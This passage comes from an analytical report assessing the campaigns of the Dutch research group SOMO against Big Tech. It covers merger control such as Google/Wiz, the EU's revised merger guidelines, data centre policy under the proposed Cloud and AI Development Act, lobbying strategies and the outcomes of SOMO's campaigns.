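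The Commission's case is stronger on data. It asked customers and rivals about the information Google would gain, and they confirmed that it was not sensitive. In SOMO's *EU sides with Big Tech*, the five groups repeated their concern about data without responding to this finding. Their complaint of a "narrow assessment based on market shares and price parameters" is not entirely fair, because the Commission also examined data and compatibility with other clouds. Their better point is that competition from Amazon and Microsoft does little for smaller cloud companies, which may find it harder to compete with any of the three.

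An independent legal commentary, MediaLaws' *EU clearance of Google/Wiz*, falls between the two. It says the deal plausibly did not deserve a ban, but calls unconditional approval after only a first review surprising. Customers may well be able to replace Wiz, but it is less clear that they could replace the whole set of security products Google has assembled through successive acquisitions. The commentary also expects the price to encourage investors to fund start-ups that a large cloud company might want to buy instead of ones that could challenge it.

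The submission had no visible effect on the result. It may have led officials to examine data or compatibility more closely, but these were obvious issues to consider with Wiz, and rival companies could have raised them too.

### Have authorities acted on AI?

In its annual report for 2025, SOMO complains that authorities in Britain, France, Portugal and the United States had found signs of anti-competitive practices but "still are not addressing the role of Big Tech" in the development of AI. That complaint was too sweeping by the end of the year. In November 2025 the European Commission opened DMA investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. In December it opened competition cases on Meta's treatment of rival chatbots on WhatsApp and on Google's use of publishers' material for AI. An investigation is only a first step, but that month Italy's competition authority also ordered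 Meta to suspend its WhatsApp rules while the authority completed its own case.

The Commission went further in a decision of 16 July 2026, which sets out how Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that search the web (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). Records of what people search for and which results they choose can help a chatbot find good sources. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, Google's privacy method had removed almost every rare search, which made the data nearly useless to rivals. The decision requires Google to share more detailed and more recent data, at a price based on its costs. The European Commission (2026) has also run proceedings on how Google must let rival AI services work with Android, its phone software.

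Other action against the same companies had little to do with AI. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) concerns how Google treats its own services in search results and how it restricts app developers.

SOMO's complaint therefore no longer holds for data or for access to users. It still largely holds for chips and for the cloud companies' investments in AI start-ups, which matter more than data or access to users in SOMO's study of 12 start-ups. The cloud investigations are the closest to the subject of that study. After them, the Commission reportedly moved to designate both cloud businesses as gatekeepers.

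It is hard to credit SOMO with any of this. SOMO was one of eight groups that called for action in the 2024 submission described in the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets & Partner Civil Society Organisations Urge EU Regulators*, but Google's duty to share search data was already in the DMA when it became law in 2022. The July decision specified how Google must comply.

### The new merger guidelines

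SOMO has a better claim to have had some influence on the EU's merger guidelines, which explain how the Commission judges whether a merger would harm competition. The old ones dated from 2004 and 2008. In September 2025 the Digital Merger Watch network set out what it wanted in *DMW’s Contribution to Merger Guidelines Review Public Consultation*, which cites the tracker's figures as evidence that the Commission had been too lenient.

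The network also pointed out that companies had notified 7,354 mergers to the Commission since 2004. The Commission investigated 176 in depth and blocked 15, or about 0.2 per cent of the total. This low figure does not prove that the Commission was too lenient, since most mergers are harmless and companies avoid proposing deals they expect it to block. Wiz may be an example. According to SOMO's research, it rejected an earlier offer from Google in 2024, partly because of doubts that regulators would approve the deal.

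One of the network's requests was that the Commission consider the size of a merger's possible harm as well as its likelihood. Under EU case law, the Commission must show that a merger will more likely than not cause significant harm to competition. A takeover with a 30 per cent chance of costing consumers €1 billion and a 70 per cent chance of saving them €100 million would pass this test, because harm is unlikely. But the expected loss is €300 million and the expected gain only €70 million, so consumers would on average be €230 million worse off. The network's approach would be difficult to apply to a young start-up, because nobody has reliable figures of this kind for one.

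The Commission published a draft on 30 April 2026 and adopted the final guidelines in December. They apply to mergers that companies notify from January 2027. The table compares the network's main requests with the Commission's draft and with its summary of the final version.

| What Digital Merger Watch asked for | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| Consider how a purchase in one market strengthens a company in others | The draft added a separate theory of harm for deals that entrench a dominant position |
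| Give more weight to matters other than price | The final version gives more attention to innovation, investment, sustainability and resilience |
| Reject arguments about the benefits of size when they help dominant companies | The final version explains when growth through mergers can help competition and when it creates harmful market power |
| Presume that some mergers by dominant companies are illegal unless the companies prove otherwise | The Commission's summary lists no such presumption |
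| Let the Commission review deals below the thresholds without a national referral | Outside the guidelines, because it requires a change in EU law |

EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the final version of the guidelines also covers killer acquisitions for the first time. The guidelines introduce an "innovation shield" to reassure companies that the Commission will not object to certain mergers involving research projects or start-ups. The shield could have made it easier for Big Tech to buy start-ups, but the draft excluded gatekeepers from it, according to the law firm analysis Skadden's *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines*, also a law firm summary, describes the new theory of harm about entrenchment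 as relevant to large technology companies.

SOMO's allies had mixed feelings about the draft. The Open Markets Institute's *‘Magic Words’ Risk Undermining Significant Progress in Merger Review Guidelines* called it a serious and overdue attempt to deal with digital markets, but warned that some of its wording could undo its progress. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the guidelines would help European companies become "global champions", a goal SOMO does not share.

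The network may have strengthened the case for the changes it welcomed, but they had other supporters and the Commission was already moving in that direction. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) lobbied on the same draft. The Commission had used an argument about entrenchment when it stopped the travel company Booking from buying eTraveli in 2023, and Digital Merger Watch cited that case in its submission. SOMO had noted in 2025 that the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, was committed to tackling killer acquisitions.

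SOMO's clearest claim to success concerns a smaller, specific request. It and other groups asked the Commission to stop academics and organisations funded by Big Tech from joining its DMA workshops without disclosing their connections. By SOMO's own account, the Commission largely adopted their recommendations. SOMO shares the credit with the other groups.

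## What does SOMO want governments to do, and what does it think stops them?

SOMO's demands range from blocking more takeovers, which authorities can already do, to building public alternatives to the big cloud companies, which would take new laws and a lot of money. The fullest list is in *Beyond Big Tech* (2024), a white paper from LobbyControl. The digital rights strategist Joe Westby drafted it with help from many campaign groups, and Silva and her SOMO colleague Vincent Kiezebrink contributed. More than 70 organisations signed the accompanying manifesto.

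### The demands, from mildest to most ambitious

The white paper recommends that authorities block more mergers and also tackle partnerships that stop short of a purchase, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. It also recommends market investigations, in which an authority studies a whole market and can order changes without first proving that a company broke the law. Britain and Germany already allow these.

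SOMO also demands interoperability, which would let competing services exchange data and work together, as phone networks do. A start-up could then move its files and software from Amazon's cloud to another provider without rebuilding them. This would weaken the lock-in that SOMO describes, but it would do little for a start-up that needs thousands of chips if only Microsoft and Google can offer that many.

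Utility-style regulation would treat a cloud company more like the owner of an electricity grid, which has to serve every customer on fair and equal terms. The argument for it is strongest in a natural monopoly, where one network can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Cloud computing has at least three large competitors, so it is not an obvious natural monopoly. LobbyControl warns that such regulation can also protect a dominant company's position.

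Structural separation goes further by forcing a company to split off a business. If Amazon had to give up its cloud, the new owner would have no reason to favour Amazon's AI models over a start-up's. Functional separation is a milder version in which the company keeps both businesses but has to run them independently. The white paper also proposes undoing past mergers and splitting Amazon's warehouses and deliveries from its online shop.

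SOMO's most ambitious demand is for public alternatives to Big Tech. Governments would pay for shared digital infrastructure and open-source software, and public bodies would be the first customers. The white paper treats this as inseparable from breaking up Big Tech, because public alternatives could not grow while the present companies dominate, and a break-up alone might only help other large companies.

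The main economic objection to separation is that one company can often do several things more cheaply than separate companies can. Google, for example, can design its chips, data centres and models to suit each other. A split could lose those savings and raise prices. Critics add that businesses that have grown together are practically impossible to separate.

LobbyControl replies that the critics have weak evidence and that companies often split up voluntarily. The British competition authority also made Meta sell Giphy after Meta had already bought it. These points reasonably answer the practical objection, but not the one about costs. Companies usually split up when they expect to gain from it, whereas a regulator would be forcing a split on a company that expects to lose. And Giphy was a recent purchase, while Amazon built its cloud business itself. To justify separating the cloud businesses,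 the white paper would need to compare the savings from keeping them within their parent companies with the harm this does to competitors, and it doesn't.

### Who would use Europe's new data centres?

SOMO's data centre study of July 2026 applies these ideas to a law that the EU is still negotiating. The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026 to address the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign companies for cloud and AI services, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). The Commission wants to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years.

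Each member state would have six months after the law takes effect to designate at least one "data centre acceleration zone", where permitting could take no more than 12 months (Markeviciute, 2026, *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*). SOMO says projects in these zones would bypass environmental assessments and community consultations. That claim seems too strong, since the proposal speeds up permits and also sets sustainability standards, but a tight deadline could leave residents less time to object.

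SOMO used data from the market research company Arizton to find out who is planning new data centres in Europe. American Big Tech companies and co-location companies, which build data centres and rent out space in them, dominated the list. SOMO then examined the five co-location companies with at least five planned projects each.

| Company | Headquarters | Owners SOMO highlights | Large customers SOMO identified |
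|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Realty | United States | Vanguard, BlackRock, Cohen & Steers | Oracle, IBM, Meta, Microsoft's LinkedIn |
| Equinix | United States | Vanguard, BlackRock | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as clients of a company Equinix bought in 2017 |
| CyrusOne | United States | KKR, BlackRock | Amazon in Paris; Microsoft before 2022 |
| Merlin Properties | Spain | Banco Santander, Nortia, BlackRock | Meta, according to press reports |
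| DATA4 | France | Brookfield Infrastructure, registered in Bermuda | Unnamed "tech giants" |

SOMO concludes that building data centres in Europe will not give Europeans control over them. Its evidence about the data centres' customers is stronger than its evidence about their owners. One of DATA4's investors says long-term contracts with technology giants take up most of DATA4's capacity. The consultancy McKinsey expects Big Tech to account for 65 per cent of European data centre demand by 2028. The Commission's own impact assessment says operators often lease new capacity to Big Tech because this brings a quicker return.

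The ownership figures are harder to interpret. SOMO describes DATA4 as fully owned by Brookfield, but also says that Brookfield has a 19 per cent stake with all the voting rights. Equinix disputed SOMO's figures for Vanguard's and BlackRock's shares without offering its own, and added in the replies SOMO published that these firms hold shares for millions of savers and do not run the company. That is a fair point about index funds, which buy shares in almost every large company, but it doesn't apply to CyrusOne, which KKR and BlackRock control.

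Equinix also said it has more than 10,500 customers worldwide, none of which provides 10 per cent or more of its revenue, so it is a poor example of a company dependent on a single cloud giant. But several cloud companies could each stay below 10 per cent and together still provide a large share of revenue, and worldwide figures do not show who will rent the new European buildings. Equinix has a joint venture with Singapore's sovereign wealth fund to build data centres for the world's largest cloud providers.

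The European Commission told SOMO that Europe's shortage has causes besides American demand, since capacity is limited, unpredictable and concentrated in a few places. It also pointed to safeguards in the draft, which would require operators in the zones to allocate resources on fair and non-discriminatory terms and bar them from reserving resources speculatively. Officials would pay particular attention to smaller companies' projects, and the Commission could give special status to projects with clear public value.

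These safeguards may stop Amazon from hoarding space it does not need, but they would not stop it from renting most of a building at the going rate. A rule against discrimination might even make it harder to reserve space for European companies and public services, as SOMO wants. Equinix gave a similar reason for rejecting Amsterdam's request to set aside space for Dutch and European customers, saying it would have to abandon its policy of treating all customers equally.

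SOMO doubts that there is a shortage of data centre capacity. It cites the Dutch think tank Leitmotiv, which found that data centres in the Netherlands use only about a third of the electricity capacity they have reserved. Digital Realty reports average occupancy of 69 per cent at its EU sites, with some as low as 6.1 per cent. These figures are a good reason to ask for better data before tripling capacity, and the Commission concedes its evidence on actual use is incomplete. But the figures do not rule out a shortage, because a new building takes time to fill and spare space in one city may not suit a customer in another.

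SOMO wants an immediate moratorium on data centres owned by Big Tech, built for it, or mainly serving it. It also wants governments to permit co-location businesses only if they reserve space for European companies and public services. Operators would have to disclose their owners, customers, energy consumption and actual use, and affected communities would get more information and a say in projects.

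The disclosure rules are the easiest of these to defend, since both sides lack good figures. The moratorium is riskier because developers may struggle to finance a building without a large tenant, and a shortage of new buildings would make the data centres that Big Tech already owns more valuable. Its scope would also be hard to define. Merlin Properties has a partnership in Barcelona with CoreWeave, an American cloud company whose customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. SOMO's definition of Big Tech doesn't include any of those three companies, so a project serving them might escape the ban.

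Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, shares part of SOMO's worry. It warns that a few large companies could crowd out others in the zones, but it wants faster permits across the EU instead of a moratorium. AI Policy Bulletin (2026) summarises Salvatore d'Ambrosio's argument that the law should give towns a voice and a share of the benefits. Local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so even governments that want more data centres have a reason to accept SOMO's demand for consultation.

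SOMO's study does not discuss the part of CADA that could most directly reduce Big Tech's business. That part would require governments to sort their cloud services into four levels of sensitivity. Foreign-controlled companies could supply the lower two, would need a rare exception for the third and could not supply the fourth. The trade body CCIA Europe calls the proposal discriminatory, while the German software company Nextcloud wants it to cover private customers too, according to Markeviciute.

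CADA is not yet law. The EPRS briefing still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament called that month for CADA to give Europe more control over essential technologies.

### The Big Tech Lobby Playbook

SOMO mainly blames lobbying for governments' failure to restrain Big Tech. Its Big Tech Lobby Playbook, a series published in February 2026, compares the companies' methods in the United States, the EU, India, Brazil, Kenya and Australia. The series describes six strategies and likens the companies' methods to the tobacco industry's campaigns against public health laws.

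| Strategy | Example from SOMO's series |
|---|---|
| Control the story | Present AI as a race that countries will lose if they regulate |
| Create an echo chamber | Fund trade bodies, think tanks and consultancies that repeat the message |
| Use their own platforms | Meta blocked news in Australia in 2021 during a dispute over a media law |
| Never stop lobbying | Challenge decisions under the DMA in court after losing the political argument |
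| Enlist the US government | Encourage trade threats against countries with strict digital rules |
| Repeat globally | Reuse in one country what worked in another |

For the EU case, SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* draws on published records and interviews with Max Bank, formerly of the campaign group LobbyControl; Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory; and an unnamed policy officer at a third civil society organisation. All three know the negotiations well, but they are campaigners. Interviews with officials who changed their minds would have been better evidence of why they did.

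The five companies spent more than €35 million on lobbying the EU in 2025. SOMO traces their influence on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, to an expert group the Commission set up in 2018. By SOMO's count, 37 of the group's 56 experts represented the technology industry. The Commission then regulated AI much as it regulates product safety, leaving many details to private standards bodies in which companies have strong influence. Vranken objects that nobody had used such standards to protect fundamental rights before.

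After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet political leaders. France, Germany and Italy then opposed strict rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and proposed codes of conduct instead. SOMO treats this as a success for lobbying. It may have been, but France and Germany also had their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, to protect.

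SOMO overstates its case when it says that the codes of conduct prevailed, because the final AI Act places binding duties on companies that make general-purpose models. A voluntary code helps those companies show that they comply. SOMO's claim that lobbying removed structural separation as a possible remedy under the DMA is also too strong, because the final law still allows structural remedies, though only against gatekeepers that systematically break the rules.

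The lobbying continued after the AI Act passed. In the first half of 2025, Big Tech met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, most often about AI. In November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the Act and delaying parts of it. The Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval to simpler AI rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

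Several groups that SOMO describes as part of the echo chamber rejected its account. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with funding from Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, called the suggestion that money shapes its conclusions "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it has also criticised these companies. ACT, a trade association funded mainly by Apple, and Allied for Startups both denied that sponsors influence their positions. The consultancy Oxera, which wrote reports for Amazon, said its conclusions were its own.

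SOMO answers that companies choose to fund groups whose analysis usually helps them. This can be true even if every analyst is sincere, because funding gives some sincere opinions a much wider audience than others. The same reasoning applies to the foundations that fund SOMO. Hidden or misleading support is more serious. The Connected Commerce Council, which Google funded, sent members of the European Parliament voting advice on behalf of small businesses, most of which did not remember signing it when journalists called. The council said it discloses its partnership with Google on its website.

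Lobbying also cannot explain every decision SOMO dislikes. The Commission gave economic reasons for approving Google's purchase of Wiz, and officials could have believed them without any pressure from Google.

### How SOMO wants to respond

SOMO's *Recoding the system* proposes eight counter-strategies. Three concern information: exposing lobbying, revealing who funds supposedly independent groups, and telling the public a more persuasive story about the harm Big Tech does. Two more are about alliances. SOMO wants campaigners on issues such as climate, children's rights and labour to work together, and politicians who face the same pressure in different countries to share their experience.

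SOMO also wants coordinated court cases and a ban on companies using their platforms to oppose proposed legislation. When Google used its services to attack a Brazilian bill on false information online, Brazil's consumer authority threatened to fine it about €159,000 an hour. Google denied wrongdoing but removed the messages. A general ban would be hard to write because companies are normally free to argue against a law, and someone would have to decide when an argument becomes manipulation.

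The last counter-strategy is to move quickly when public attention shifts. In August 2025 a viral video showed how platforms profited from content that sexualised children. Brazil passed a child protection law within a month, after years of slow progress. This suggests that lobbying is less effective when a harm is easy to see. That is a problem for SOMO's work on AI, because issues such as cloud contracts are unlikely to attract similar public attention.

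### Amazon's badges and funding disclosure

In early 2024 the European Parliament withdrew all 14 of Amazon's access badges, which SOMO calls a "major victory". Amazon had declined to attend hearings about working conditions in its warehouses, and the employment committee asked the Parliament to act. SOMO was one of more than 30 trade unions and other groups that supported the request. The Parliament had removed a company's lobbying access only once before, from Monsanto in 2017, according to UNI Europa's *Victory*.

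The ban had limited practical effect. Amazon's lobbyists could still enter the buildings as visitors, according to Computer Weekly. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Parliament ban doesn’t impact Amazon’s meetings with lawmakers* that they held 66 meetings with members of the Parliament in about a year.

The ban has changed since SOMO described it. Senior Amazon executives attended a hearing on 28 January 2026, and in March the Parliament began the process of restoring the badges. It made their return conditional on a committee visit to Amazon's premises and planned a review after six months, according to Agence Europe's *Amazon lobbyists should, in principle, regain their permanent European Parliament access badges* (2026). The campaign had demanded that Amazon face questions from the Parliament, so the outcome is partly a success. Two years without badges may have helped persuade Amazon to attend.

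SOMO and its allies won funding disclosure for the Commission's DMA workshops, a smaller result that directly serves the aim of revealing hidden ties. SOMO also says that experts used its joint research with Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl to answer two Big Tech-funded academics who had attacked the DMA in the US Congress.

### Can reforms "transcend capitalism"?

In its 2025 strategy review, SOMO decided that capitalism cannot be made compatible with justice and equality, and that it is working "to end, or rather, transcend capitalism". Its director, Gaughran, wrote that everything else is "just nibbling around the edges". That description also fits much of SOMO's work on AI, because merger control and interoperability are meant to make markets more competitive. Even if they succeeded completely, start-ups could choose among many cloud companies, but all of them would still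 be run for profit.

The reforms could still be steps towards something more radical. A smaller Amazon would have less money to spend on opposing a public cloud, which is roughly the reasoning in *Beyond Big Tech*. But customers who are happy with a competitive market might see less need for a public cloud. The more radical goal could also cause practical difficulties. A competition official has to apply competition law regardless of SOMO's views on capitalism, and SOMO's opponents can use the slogan to dismiss a submission that makes a narrow and sensible point.

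The review admits that radical change could hurt millions of people, possibly billions, because their jobs and pensions depend on companies' profits. It calls for strong safety nets and a clear plan. Equinix pointed out that some of those pensions are invested in the data centre companies that SOMO criticises. SOMO's proposals for data centres do not say how to protect the people who hold those pensions.
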